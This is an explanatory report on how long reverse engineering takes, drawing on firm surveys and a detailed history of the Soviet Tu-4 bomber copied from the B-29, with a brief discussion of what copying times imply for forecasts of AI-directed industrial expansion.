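# How Fast Reverse Engineering Works, and What It Implies for AI-Directed Production

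## What reverse engineering is and why its speed matters

Reverse engineering is working out how to make a product by studying the product itself, without its maker's help. An engineer obtains a specimen, takes it apart, measures and tests the pieces, and tries to learn enough for a factory to make copies. Firms and governments have done this to products such as boat hulls, missiles, computer chips and software. The law has generally allowed it when they bought the specimen on the open market.

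*The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) defines reverse engineering as any extraction of know-how from a human-made artifact. It also quotes an older US Supreme Court definition, in which the engineer starts with the known product and works backward "to divine the process which aided in its development or manufacture". The older definition has the advantage of mentioning the process, since an engineer can learn what an object is while still knowing little about how it was made. This gap is wide for ordinary manufactured goods, because much of the know-how remains in the factory when the goods are sold. An unencrypted film or sound recording, by contrast, exposes everything needed to copy it. Software falls in between, because it contains the information but extracting it takes difficult, patient analysis.

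Many people take products apart to repair them, to build something compatible with them, or, in the case of weapons, to learn how to defeat them. Others want to copy the product, and this is the purpose that matters for how fast industry can grow. A copy can be an exact clone or a functional equivalent, which does the same job with a different internal design.

### What the imitator has to work with

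The originator of a product is the firm or state that designed and first made it. People use the term "reverse engineering" when the imitator got nothing from the originator, and often also when it got quite a lot. Copying times from one kind of case are a poor guide to the other.

Artifact-only copying is reverse engineering with the least help: the copier has specimens of the product but no drawings, licence or advice. ABA's *Reverse Engineering* (2017), a chapter in an American Bar Association handbook on economic espionage, defines the whole practice this way, as duplicating an item without access to its plans. The Soviet K-13 missile began with a specimen. In 1958 the United States armed Taiwan's fighters with the heat-seeking Sidewinder missile, and on 28 September one hit a Chinese MiG-17 and stuck in the fuselage without exploding. The Soviet Union persuaded China to hand it over,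 and Soviet engineers copied it. *Buy, Build, or Steal* (Saunders and Wiseman, 2011), a study of Chinese military aviation, quotes a Soviet engineer who compared the captured missile to a university course in missile construction.

Other imitators have a specimen and some of the paperwork, either stolen or kept from an earlier arrangement. China was in roughly that position after 1960. It had learned to build aircraft from Soviet designs by agreement, but after the two governments fell out and the Soviet advisers went home, Chinese factories kept making the 1950s designs and reverse-engineered whatever the technical information didn't cover. Saunders and Wiseman point out that espionage yields material haphazardly and can lead an industry into dead ends. A country with little production capacity can fail to build an aircraft even when it has the blueprint.

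A licence helps, though how much depends on its terms. Licensed production means making someone else's design with their permission, usually with drawings, tooling and advice. Saunders and Wiseman call it coproduction and describe a wide range of deals. At one end, the supplier ships complete kits for the buyer to put together, which teaches little beyond assembly. At the other, the supplier provides blueprints, machines, technical assistance and production technology, enough for the buyer to build whole aircraft from scratch. Suppliers seldom volunteer this full technology transfer. They would rather keep selling components, unless they have a strategic reason to build up the other country's industry.

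A competitor can also obtain a licence partway through reverse engineering a product. Samuelson and Scotchmer note that an originator may become more willing to share its know-how once it sees a competitor making progress without it, and that the competitor may still want the licence if it can't work out the fine details. Such a case starts as artifact-only copying but ends with licensed know-how, so the total time it took shouldn't be attributed to reverse engineering alone.

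An imitator can also hire the originator's former staff, with or without the originator's approval. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* raises the possibility that a new nuclear state might have found its workforce by recruiting unemployed Soviet weapons scientists. It is not obvious why a government would hire people if it could get the documents.

### Know-how, and the capacity to use it

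Much of the explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and that isn't written down anywhere. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave the example of a cyclist who knows how to stay upright but cannot say how she does it. Her theory of it may even be wrong.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent decades watching scientists learn from one another, defines tacit knowledge as abilities that pass between scientists by personal contact and that people cannot, or simply have not, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions (Collins 2001). The term therefore includes knowledge that could be written down. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) he recalls following, from 1970 on, the groups that were trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser. The journals carried very good information on how to do it, but nobody who relied on them alone got a laser to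 work. The problem was the lead from the capacitor to the top electrode. A builder with only the circuit diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made this lead too long. A long lead has too much inductance (it resists quick changes of current) for the laser to fire. People who had spent time in a laboratory with a working laser had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode, and they built a frame too.

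A short wire can be described in words, unlike the cyclist's balance, but the published accounts left it out. Anyone with a working laser in front of them could have seen it. The story therefore shows the risk of relying on documents without a specimen. An imitator who has only the object lacks different information. They can see the frame, but not the temperature of the furnace that made the metal.

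Some gaps of this kind stay open for a long time. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) reports that about twenty years passed before Western laboratories repeated Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which describes how slowly its vibrations die away. He attributes part, but not all, of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

An imitator also needs relevant prior knowledge. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the title term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, much as students who have mastered algebra find calculus easier. Firms build absorptive capacity partly as a by-product of their own research and production, and a firm that neglects a field early on may be shut out of it later.

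They were writing about knowledge. For machines, the term has to be slightly broader and include the skills, laboratories and factories that an imitator must already have to use what it learns. Saunders and Wiseman distinguish the know-how to design and make parts from the industrial capacity to fabricate and assemble them, and a developing country may lack either.

A copying time therefore depends on both the product and the imitator. If two countries copy the same missile, the one that already has a missile industry will very likely finish first, but its copying time will not include the years it spent building that industry.

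### Where the clock starts and where it stops

The copying delay is the time from a starting event to a named milestone. Because both the event and the milestone can be chosen in different ways, a single case of copying usually yields several different delays, even for the same product and the same imitator with the same help.

The time it takes to copy something can be measured from the day the imitator gets a specimen or from the day someone orders the copy. The Soviet Union had American B-29 bombers for months before the order came to copy them as the Tu-4. Companies face a similar delay, since a competitor must first notice a new product and decide that it is worth copying. The Sidewinder missile struck the MiG on 28 September 1958, but Soviet engineers could begin only after China handed it over.

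At the other end there are three milestones to keep apart:

- The first working copy is the first unit from the imitator's own workshops that does the original's job. It flies, or fires, or runs.
- Acceptance comes when the people who will use the copy, or a regulator, agree after testing that it is good enough.
- Series production begins when a factory makes the copy in regular numbers. Output then still has to climb from the first units to the full planned rate, a climb that engineers call the production ramp.

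They need not come in that order. A government in a hurry may start series production with the trials still under way.

Suppose a country captures a radar in 2000, orders a copy in 2002, has a working copy in 2004, accepts the design in 2006 and begins series production in 2007. These dates are invented, and each refers to the start of the year.

| Clock starts at | Years to first working copy | Years to acceptance | Years to series production |
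|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the specimen (2000) | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| The order to copy (2002) | 2 | 4 | 5 |

One historian could write that the copy took two years and another that it took seven, and both would be right.

Parts of a complex product can also reach a milestone at different times. China developed its J-11B fighter through licensed production and reverse engineering of the Russian Su-27, and the J-11B still used imported Russian engines when Saunders and Wiseman wrote in 2011. Whether China had copied the aircraft by then depends on whether one counts the engine.

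Saunders and Wiseman estimate that a country that buys a foreign fighter may wait four to five years between signing the deal and having a unit ready to operate it. Delivery and training take time however a country gets its aircraft, so the date of entry into service is a poor measure of how long the copying took.

### Who cares how long it takes

The copying delay is a large part of why invention is profitable for a company. Samuelson and Scotchmer argue that the legal right to reverse-engineer does manufacturers little harm, because copying is generally slow, costly, or both, and the originator can earn back its research spending in the meantime. They cite surveys in which manufacturers relied on this lead time more than on patents. The lead time can shrink to almost nothing, as when a copyist takes a mould directly from a rival's boat hull. Some American states banned this in the 1970s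 and 1980s, and Samuelson and Scotchmer think such restrictions may be sound where copying has become so cheap and easy. Judges need estimates of the delay too, because when one firm has stolen another's trade secret, a court may base the length of its order against the thief partly on how long honest reverse engineering would have taken.

Governments care about the speed of reverse engineering for military reasons, but scholars disagree about whether imitation saves time or money. Samuelson and Scotchmer expect an imitator to spend less of both than the originator did, in part because it can skip the approaches that failed. Much writing on international relations likewise credits latecomer states with an "advantage of backwardness", because they can use the leader's research for free and close the gap fairly quickly. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that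 imitation no longer saves time or money, because weapons have become so much more complex since the second industrial revolution that the added difficulty of imitating them offsets whatever globalisation and better communications have done to spread technology. Their evidence is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. Both cases involve the most advanced weapons of their day, so the argument may not apply to simpler products such as rifles or pumps.

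Forecasts about AI are a newer reason to care about the speed of reverse engineering. Some people expect that AI able to do human work would let industry expand very fast by multiplying machines and factories of existing design. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year with production methods already in use. Past copying times seem relevant to how fast that could go, because they show how long capable people, sometimes with state backing, took to make a design from someone else's factory work in their own. If copying a single bomber or jet engine took years, that is still weaker evidence against yearly doubling than it might seem. AI might shorten the old delays, and an AI-directed buildout might not need to copy from specimens if the people running it already had the drawings and the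 factories.

Past copying times could be read as either the longest or the shortest time an AI-directed industry would need for such a buildout. On the first reading, engineers with slide rules and one captured specimen managed the job in so many years, so successors with better tools should need no longer. On the second, those engineers had every resource their government could give them and still took that long, so nobody should count on beating them. Which reading is right depends on what took up the time, and the answer may well differ between a rifle and a jet engine.

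## The stages of a copy and how long firms say imitation takes

The copying delay alone doesn't show which part of the work was slow. *Metrics for Evaluating the Barrier and Time to Reverse Engineer a Product* (Harston and Mattson, 2010) cites a four-stage scheme by the engineering writer Ingle, in which a team evaluates the product, documents its findings, verifies a prototype and then implements the project. That scheme follows a project's paperwork, but dividing the work by what the copier has to find out or build is more useful for explaining a delay. This gives five stages: shape, materials, process, qualification and series production.

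### What happens in each stage

In the shape stage, engineers measure one or more specimens and produce drawings or a computer model. The main difficulty is that a specimen has one exact size, while a drawing gives a permitted range. If the hole in a gear measures 20.01 millimetres, the originator may have allowed anything up to 20.02, or anything up to 20.10. If the copier guesses too wide a range, the parts don't fit together. Too narrow a range means paying for precision the product doesn't need. Bad fits show up quickly, usually when someone tries to assemble the first copies.

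Some shapes are also hard to measure. *The fundamentals of barriers to reverse engineering* (Curtis, Harston and Mattson, 2011) gives the complex surfaces of turbine blades and hidden or microscopic features as examples. Other shapes are easy to measure but numerous, such as the keys on a keyboard, an example from Harston and Mattson.

Their model of the time this takes borrows the mathematics of a capacitor losing its charge, because engineers recover information quickly at first and slowly towards the end. Suppose a product contains K₀ relevant facts and an engineer begins by recovering F₀ of them per hour. The equations then reduce to this formula for the time until only K facts remain unknown:

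T = (K₀ / F₀) × ln(K₀ / K)

An engineer who started at 30 dimensions an hour and never slowed down would find 300 dimensions in ten hours. Under the formula, finding 95% of them takes about 30 hours. Harston (2009), in *A Methodology for Designing Product Components with Built-in Barriers to Reverse Engineering*, reports an average error of 12.2% for such estimates across the products he analysed. The formula counts the hours one person works until they know enough about the object, and doesn't include the time to make a copy.

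In the materials stage, the copier has to test samples from the specimen in a laboratory, write a specification and find a supplier. An instrument can give the chemical composition of a steel in minutes, but two pieces with the same composition can differ greatly in strength, depending on how they were heated and cooled. Harston and Mattson mention heat-treating only part of a component as a barrier to copying, because a sample from one spot then misleads the copier about the rest. Harston's thesis also proposes that designers deliberately alter a metal's microstructure (the arrangement of its crystals) so that copies perform in ways the copier doesn't expect. Even after identifying a material correctly, a copier may find that nobody will sell it. A simple hardness test may reveal a mistake in the material, but some mistakes may appear only much later, when a part cracks or wears out early.

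In the process stage, the copier needs machines, skilled workers and enough material to waste while developing a sequence of operations, and the tools to carry them out, that produces a good part nearly every time. A finished part keeps only traces of its manufacture, such as tool marks. Harston and Mattson's examples of the information in a product include geometry, material, function, electrical conductivity and colour, but not the production method. Failure in this stage often looks like partial success. For example, a workshop makes one excellent part and then scraps the next nine. The scrap rate is the first sign that somebody has misunderstood a step.

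Qualification requires finished copies, test equipment and time, and ends in acceptance or a list of faults. Some of the testing is hard to speed up. Proving to users that a bearing lasts 5,000 hours takes about seven months of running it day and night, unless engineers can devise a harsher, shorter test that the users trust. If a copy has a fault, a failed test is better than a weak test program that misses the fault and leaves users to find it.

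Series production needs the accepted design, the proven process, trained workers, suppliers and enough machines. Problems that did not show up in ten carefully made prototypes can appear at this stage, because ordinary shifts are now doing work that the company's best machinist did on the prototypes. Output may fall below plan, or units may vary more than they should.

The first working copy normally arrives at the end of the process stage, and acceptance at the end of qualification.

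### Why the stages don't simply add up

Engineers can work on several stages at once. They can look for steel while a colleague is still drawing the part, though they can't heat-treat steel that hasn't arrived. The total time is therefore the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Project planners call this chain the critical path. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the durations of the steps along a chain, then

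T = the largest value of (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) among all the chains in the project

Take a hardened steel gear from a gearbox. The durations below are invented, and the copier has two specimens.

| Step | Stage | Weeks | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Measure and draw the gear | Shape | 2 | nothing |
| B. Analyse the steel | Materials | 1 | nothing |
| C. Obtain the steel | Materials | 6 | B |
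| D. Order a cutter that matches the teeth | Process | 5 | A |
| E. Try out heat treatments | Process | 4 | C |
| F. Make the first gears | Process | 1 | D and E |
| G. Run the gears in a gearbox | Qualification | 8 | F |
| H. Make the first regular batch | Series production | 3 | G |

The steps add up to 30 weeks, but the project takes 23, the length of its longest chain of steps (B, C, E, F, G and H). The chain through the drawing and the cutter takes only 19 weeks, so a scanner that cut the measuring from two weeks to a day would not shorten the project.

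With only one specimen, step B must wait for step A, because testing the steel's hardness below the surface means sawing the gear in half, which is better done after measuring it. The total rises to 25 weeks, and the scanner now saves nearly two weeks. How much time a faster step saves therefore depends on what else is going on at the time, which matters for any estimate of how much AI could shorten a copying delay.

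Chains can also form because people are scarce. If the same metallurgist has to analyse the steel for forty different parts, the analyses must be done one after another, even though nothing in the engineering requires it. Converting an estimate in person-hours, like Harston and Mattson's, into calendar time requires knowing how many people will work on the job.

The formula doesn't account for failures. If the gears wear out in the gearbox because the hardened layer is too thin, the copier must repeat the heat treatment trials, make new gears and run them again. This adds 13 weeks and brings the total to 36. Two such failures would more than double the original 23 weeks. Much of the uncertainty about how long a real copy will take probably comes from not knowing how many failures there will be.

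### What firms reported

The economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published a study of imitation in 1981. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they chose major firms in the north-eastern United States more or less at random from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, and then 48 products those firms had recently introduced. The researchers asked how much it cost and how long it took to imitate each product legally, and compared the answers with the innovator's cost and time.

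Imitation cost covered everything from applied research through prototypes and factory equipment to the start of manufacturing and marketing. Imitation time ran from the beginning of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale. In this report's terms, that is roughly from the order to copy until near the start of series production.

On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. But for about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more than 100%. For about one product in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating, though the imitation was no better than the original. Mansfield says that in many of these cases the innovator had more specialised experience with related products and processes, which rivals couldn't get from its patents.

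Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, attributes much of the variation in cost to three things: the share of the innovator's spending that went on research, whether the product was a drug under the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, and whether it was a new use for a material that another firm had patented. The first two fit the stage model. An imitator can presumably skip much of the research, because the product on the market already shows that the idea works, but it can't skip the trials a regulator requires unless the regulator allows it.

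The 70% ratio can't be converted into years because the underlying time isn't stated. Mansfield does report that rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction.

Actual durations come from a larger survey of 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of business, reported by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. The managers were asked about typical experience in their industry, not just at their own firms. One question was how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. The table gives the number of industries whose median answer fell in each time range.

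| Innovation | Up to 1 year | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 5 years | More than 5 years | Timely duplication not possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical product, no patent | 85 | 39 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Major product, no patent | 25 | 89 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Major product, patented | 8 | 64 | 40 | 8 | 9 |
| Typical process, no patent | 74 | 47 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Major process, no patent | 22 | 84 | 17 | 2 | 4 |

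Managers in two-thirds of industries expected an ordinary new product without a patent to be duplicated within a year. For a major unpatented product, the usual answer was one to three years. Patents lengthened the delay, but a government copying a captured weapon can ignore them, so the unpatented rows better show how long the engineering takes.

Levin and colleagues also asked about the cost of imitation as a percentage of the innovator's research and development spending. For a major unpatented product, the median industry's answer was 51% to 75%. Mansfield's 65% falls in that range, but his figure includes factories and marketing for both the imitator and the innovator, so the two don't measure quite the same thing.

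In a few industries, such as guided missiles, electric welding apparatus, and drives and gears, duplication was very expensive whether or not the innovator had a patent. Levin and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the products, which presumably makes reverse engineering expensive.

The managers also rated seven ways of learning about a rival's technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new products, reverse engineering scored 4.83, behind the firm's own independent research at 5.00 and ahead of licensing at 4.62. For new production processes, reverse engineering fell to 4.07, while licensing scored 4.58 and independent research 4.76. No other score changed nearly as much, as one would expect if an engineer who takes a product apart learns more about the product than about how it was made.

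It is a little surprising, then, that the managers thought new processes took only slightly longer to duplicate than new products. Firms may have learned about processes by licensing them or hiring the people who ran them. If so, the survey is little help in estimating how long the process stage takes when a firm has only the specimen to work from.

Mansfield also studied how soon firms learn about a rival's technology, using data from 100 American firms, in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. Levin and colleagues point out that duplicating a technology should take at least as long as learning about it. The two delays can overlap, so adding them would be wrong.

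Later work has tended to measure related things. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to track how ideas spread through the US economy. Between firms, the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's, probably because a citation appears only after someone has learned of the idea, used it and written up the result. A citation also doesn't mean that anyone has copied a product.

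### Who is missing from the answers

Levin and colleagues drew their sample from publicly traded companies with substantial research spending, and 41.6% of those they approached replied. When they asked how many firms could duplicate a major new product, the most common answer was three to five, and in 27 of 129 industries it was two or fewer. The imitation times reported in these surveys therefore describe a handful of firms that already had the expertise to understand and use outside technology.

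The evidence is also biased towards copies that succeeded. Suppose ten firms set out to copy the same pump. Four succeed after two years, and six give up after five. Anyone who studies only the pumps on sale will conclude that copying takes two years, although most of the firms that tried still had no copy after five. Richard Gilbert made a similar point about competition in research in a published comment on the survey by Levin and colleagues, noting that firms that had failed weren't there to answer. Military history probably has the same bias, since a copied bomber that entered service leaves far more records than a copy that engineers abandoned.

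Mansfield's sample partly avoids the problem because it includes 14 products that no one had yet imitated. For those he relied on detailed estimates from the innovating firms, which he thought reliable. But the firms knew their own costs and were guessing at an imitator's, and a company may well overestimate how hard its product is to copy. The other 34 products are better evidence, but rivals had already copied all of them.

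The surveys leave out failures, which makes copying look faster and more certain. But firms also copy at the most profitable speed, which may be well below the speed they could manage. Levin and colleagues knew of evidence that companies in some industries can copy faster by spending more, which is why they asked about duplication that would have a significant effect on the market. Mansfield's work on new techniques in coal, steel, railways and brewing shows that reluctance can account for much of a delay. It generally took more than ten years after a technique's first commercial use for all the major firms to begin using it, and how fast it spread depended partly on its profitability and installation cost. A government that wants a weapon copied in wartime may pay for faster copying than any firm would choose.

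The surveys also cover one innovation at a time. An American electronics firm copying a rival's instrument in the 1980s could presumably buy metal, machine tools and standard components from existing suppliers. The one to three years that managers gave for a major product is the time needed to copy that product when the rest of the industry already exists.

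## The Soviet Tu-4, copied from the B-29

When the Soviet Union began copying the American B-29 bomber in 1945, it still lacked much of the industry the job required. Boeing's B-29 was one of the heaviest bombers yet built, and its crew sat in pressurised cabins and aimed most of its guns by remote control. Soviet engineers had whole aircraft to study but no help from Boeing. Their copy, the Tu-4, is probably the best-documented case of copying a complex machine from physical examples alone.

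Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, which relies heavily on the memoirs of the Soviet equipment specialist Leonid Kerber, reports that Soviet intelligence had collected manuals, photographs and stolen technical material on the B-29 before any of the bombers landed in the Soviet Union. The captured aircraft also carried several manuals. Such manuals mostly explain how to fly and maintain an aircraft, so they were probably more useful to the test pilots than to the factories.

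### From the first landing to regular service

The United States had turned down several Soviet requests for B-29s under Lend-Lease, its wartime scheme for supplying allies. In 1944, American crews who got into trouble on raids against Japanese targets began landing near Vladivostok. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. The first landed on 29 July 1944, according to Smithsonian and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). *Tupolev* (Duffy and Kandalov, 1996) gives 7 July, which would add three weeks to any interval measured from the first landing. Another B-29 crashed in August, and two more landed safely in November.

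Semyon Reidel, a Soviet navy test pilot who could read English, relabelled the switches with the help of a dictionary and first flew one of the bombers in January 1945. Tests continued until July, by which time the government had ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 and organise its production. The archival history by Засыпкин, Костырченко and colleagues (2011), in *История отечественной авиапромышленности*, dates this decision to 6 June 1945 and the aviation ministry's detailed order to two weeks later.

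Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, left a second on the ground for reference, and kept the third flying. They also had parts from the wreck, so they could damage parts in testing without losing the measurements.

A full-scale mock-up was ready in late summer 1946. The first Tu-4 rolled out of the factory at Kazan on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May. The air force accepted its first aircraft on 31 March 1948. According to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, an article by a Canadian museum curator, the Tu-4 became fully operational in mid-1949.

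| Event | Date | Months from first specimen | Months from the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock-up ready | Late summer 1946 | about 25 | about 15 |
| Roll-out | 28 February 1947 | 31 | 21 |
| First flight (first working copy) | 19 May 1947 | 34 | 23 |
| First aircraft accepted | 31 March 1948 | 44 | 34 |
| Fully operational | Mid-1949 | about 59 | about 49 |

In the ten months between the two starting dates, test flights showed Moscow what the aircraft could do and gave Soviet crews practice with it. The 23-month figure therefore slightly understates how long the copying took.

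The program was late by one deadline and on time by another. It delivered the first aircraft eleven months after the ministry's June 1946 deadline. Duffy and Kandalov write that Tupolev told Stalin a duplicate would take at least three years, and that Stalin insisted on having aircraft ready for the August 1947 air show. Three Tu-4s flew at the show, so Smithsonian describes the program as on schedule. Tupolev's estimate looks close if "a duplicate" means one that the air force would accept, which took 34 months.

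### Measuring the parts

The engineers took the aircraft apart in the reverse of the order that Boeing and its suppliers had assembled it. They numbered, photographed, weighed, measured and described each piece, and assigned it to a team or factory to reproduce.

Some later accounts say that this work produced 105,000 drawings, but that figure is almost certainly the number of parts. *Piece By Piece*, a 2001 CBS News report on research by the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, says that the engineers measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings. Smithsonian magazine gives the same two figures and adds that a thousand draughtsmen did the drawing. Many of an aircraft's parts are identical or very similar, so one would expect fewer drawings than parts.

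These figures also suggest that drawing didn't limit the project's speed. Forty thousand drawings by a thousand people is 40 each, or less than one a week if the work took the whole first year. Many of the draughtsmen probably worked on it for only part of that time, and some drawings would have needed several revisions. Still, faster measuring alone probably wouldn't have saved many months.

The Kazan factory sent 106 people to Tupolev's workshop in Moscow so that it could plan production methods while the drawings were still being made.

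### Sheet metal in the wrong sizes

The B-29's aluminium skin had a standard thickness of one sixteenth of an inch, or 1.5875 millimetres. Soviet mills rolled sheet to metric sizes and could not make that thickness. Tupolev's team therefore used sheets between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick, and had to check the strength of each aluminium part before choosing its thickness.

As an invented example, suppose the team had to choose between 1.5 and 1.8 millimetre sheet for one panel, both within the range it used. The thinner sheet is about 5.5% lighter than the American one and about 5.5% weaker when pulled. But a flat sheet's stiffness is proportional to the cube of its thickness, so the thinner sheet is also about 16% less stiff and buckles more easily. The thicker sheet is about 46% stiffer but 13% heavier. Always choosing the thicker sheet would have made the bomber too heavy to fly far,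 and always choosing the thinner one would have made it weak. Despite these substitutions, the Tu-4 weighed only about 1% more than the B-29.

The same question arose with electrical wire, because changing its diameter alters both its weight and how much current it can carry. The sources disagree about how much of the aircraft went metric. Duffy and Kandalov write that Tupolev decided to keep American measurements, and that some Soviet industries still used them more than twenty years later. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes draughtsmen converting the drawings to metric units. Both accounts could be true if the sheet metal was metric and some of the fittings were not.

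### Materials and the failed shopping trip

The aviation ministry put its materials institute in charge of identifying every structural material in the B-29 and ordering the unfamiliar ones from Soviet factories. Plastics, synthetic fabrics, rubber and lubricants were especially hard, because the Soviet chemical industry made quite different ones.

Soviet officials first tried to buy equipment and materials from the United States. According to Засыпкин and colleagues, the equipment they wanted included radar sets, blind-landing equipment, propellers, wheels, starters, bearings, spark plugs and 60 kinds of instrument. They also wanted 26 metallic and 24 non-metallic materials, including 35 tonnes of stainless steel and 300 tonnes of rubber. But relations between the two countries were getting worse, and the Americans set conditions that the Soviet side couldn't meet.

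The list is a good guide to where people who knew Soviet industry expected trouble. It includes no sections of wing or fuselage. Although spark plugs and bearings are small and easy to measure, the officials wanted to import both, presumably because the materials and manufacturing were difficult.

Soviet industry then had to make nearly everything itself. The large tyres were an exception. Smithsonian reports that Soviet agents bought them on the war-surplus market in the West.

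### Instruments, the gun computer and hundreds of suppliers

Засыпкин and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the onboard equipment, much of which Soviet industry had never made. They estimate that this equipment required twenty times as much labour to make as the instruments of the Pe-8, the older Soviet four-engined bomber.

The most famous item was the system that aimed the guns. The cabins were pressurised, so the gunners couldn't fire through large openings. They sat behind transparent domes and tracked targets through sights. Electrical links connected the sights to General Electric computers, which directed gun turrets elsewhere on the fuselage. A gunner with a better view could take over a colleague's turret.

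I. I. Toropov's team copied this system successfully, to Tupolev's amazement. The computers were analogue, which may have helped because engineers could measure the physical components that did the calculating. Measurements alone would not have explained the calculation, but the team must have understood a good deal of it, since the Tu-4 carried different guns whose shells needed a different aiming correction for their flight.

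Tupolev drew on some 64 design bureaus and over 900 factories, institutes and other bodies, by Smithsonian's count. Засыпкин and colleagues say "over 500" factories and research institutes, perhaps because they counted fewer kinds of organisation. Nobody could have supervised so many suppliers personally, so at Tupolev's request each ministry involved named an official, often a deputy minister, who was responsible for its deliveries. An official whose parts came late or were badly made had to explain this to Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police.

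Tupolev's dispatcher filled out four cards for each part on order, so that Tupolev, the aviation ministry, the supplying ministry and the factory each had one. The timetable covered a wall. When samples arrived, Tupolev's team put the American original next to the Soviet versions and compared their weights and test reports. The supplier often had to try again.

Stalin's order to copy exactly made this arrangement workable. When the designer of a new aircraft changes a pump, its bracket, pipes and wiring may have to change too, and several suppliers must then wait for new instructions. With a B-29 in Moscow, a factory could start on the pump immediately, confident that the other factories' parts would fit it. Some suppliers argued for using their own existing products, but Tupolev generally refused. Hundreds of suppliers could therefore work at the same time, though the aircraft could not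 be finished until the slowest had delivered.

Tupolev also built an airliner, the Tu-70, which gives some idea of how long the Tu-4 had to wait for Soviet-made parts. The Tu-70 had a new Soviet fuselage, but its engines, tail, undercarriage and most of its wings came from a B-29. It flew on 27 November 1946, almost six months before the first Tu-4. Soviet workers could evidently build a large pressurised fuselage by then, but the bomber needed Soviet versions of everything else too.

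### What Tupolev did not copy

Zasypkin and colleagues report that the ministry's original order listed exceptions to exact copying. The Tu-4 was to have Soviet engines, guns, batteries and equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Its short-wave radio was to be based on a newer American model, which Duffy and Kandalov identify as the radio in the B-25 bombers that the Soviet Union had received under Lend-Lease.

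Of these exceptions, the engine mattered most for the schedule. Arkadiy Shvetsov's ASh-73TK came from a line of Soviet engines based on American Wright engines, which the Soviet Union had built under licence since the 1930s. Duffy and Kandalov write that Shvetsov copied the B-29's Wright engine, but according to the other accounts, he did not. Only the turbochargers, which keep an engine supplied with air at high altitude, were copies of the American ones.

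Copying the B-29's engine would very likely have taken longer, because its American makers were still struggling with it. The first engines built to the familiar Soviet design still overheated, and some caught fire. When the first Tu-4 flew, its engines had a working life of only 25 hours.

Stories that Soviet engineers also copied pointless details are partly true. They reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage and the colours of the interior. Kerber told Smithsonian's author that they did this so that Beria's police could not accuse them of ignoring Stalin's instructions.

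### The year after the first flight

The first Tu-4 flew without much of its equipment. The factory then spent almost a year waiting for components from other factories and extending the engines' life to 200 hours. Series production continued in the meantime, and when the air force accepted its first Tu-4, another 59 that had not passed inspection stood on the factory's airfield.

The Kazan factory delivered only 17 aircraft by the end of 1948, and 120 in 1949. The increase is a poor measure of how fast the factory could build them, because some of the aircraft delivered in 1949 may have been standing on the airfield since early 1948. The delivery figures mostly reflect how long it took to fix the faults.

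The first twenty aircraft went into a test program. Duffy and Kandalov say that it ran into few difficulties, but Kandalov was a senior member of the Tupolev bureau, and other accounts report more problems. Smithsonian describes runaway propellers, failed de-icing and landing gear that would not extend. During one engine fire, a test pilot ordered his crew to parachute out, and nine of the eleven men had jumped before the fire died down. He landed the aircraft safely.

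Two more factories later joined production. The usual figure for the total built is 847, from Duffy and Kandalov, while Ingenium says about a thousand. Засыпкин and colleagues report that the air force received 1,295 between 1948 and 1953. The figure of 847 may well be too low, since Duffy admits in his preface that the production figures he and Kandalov collected are far from complete. It is also suspiciously close to 845, which Smithsonian gives as the size of the fleet during the Korean War, not the number built.

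### Compared with Boeing's timetable and the "64"

The US Army ordered prototypes of the B-29 from Boeing in August 1940, and the first one flew on 21 September 1942, about 25 months later. The first Tu-4 flew 23 months after the order to copy the B-29. On this measure, copying took about 94% as long as the original development, while Mansfield found an average of 70% among American firms.

The copy did no better at later milestones. The B-29 first went into combat on 5 June 1944, about 45 months after the order for prototypes, while the Tu-4 needed about 49 months to become fully operational. These milestones are not quite equivalent, because the Americans were at war and used a bomber that still had serious engine trouble, while the Soviet air force, in peacetime, could leave unsatisfactory aircraft on the factory's airfield. Boeing had also studied large pressurised bombers before August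 1940, so its real development time was somewhat longer than 25 months.

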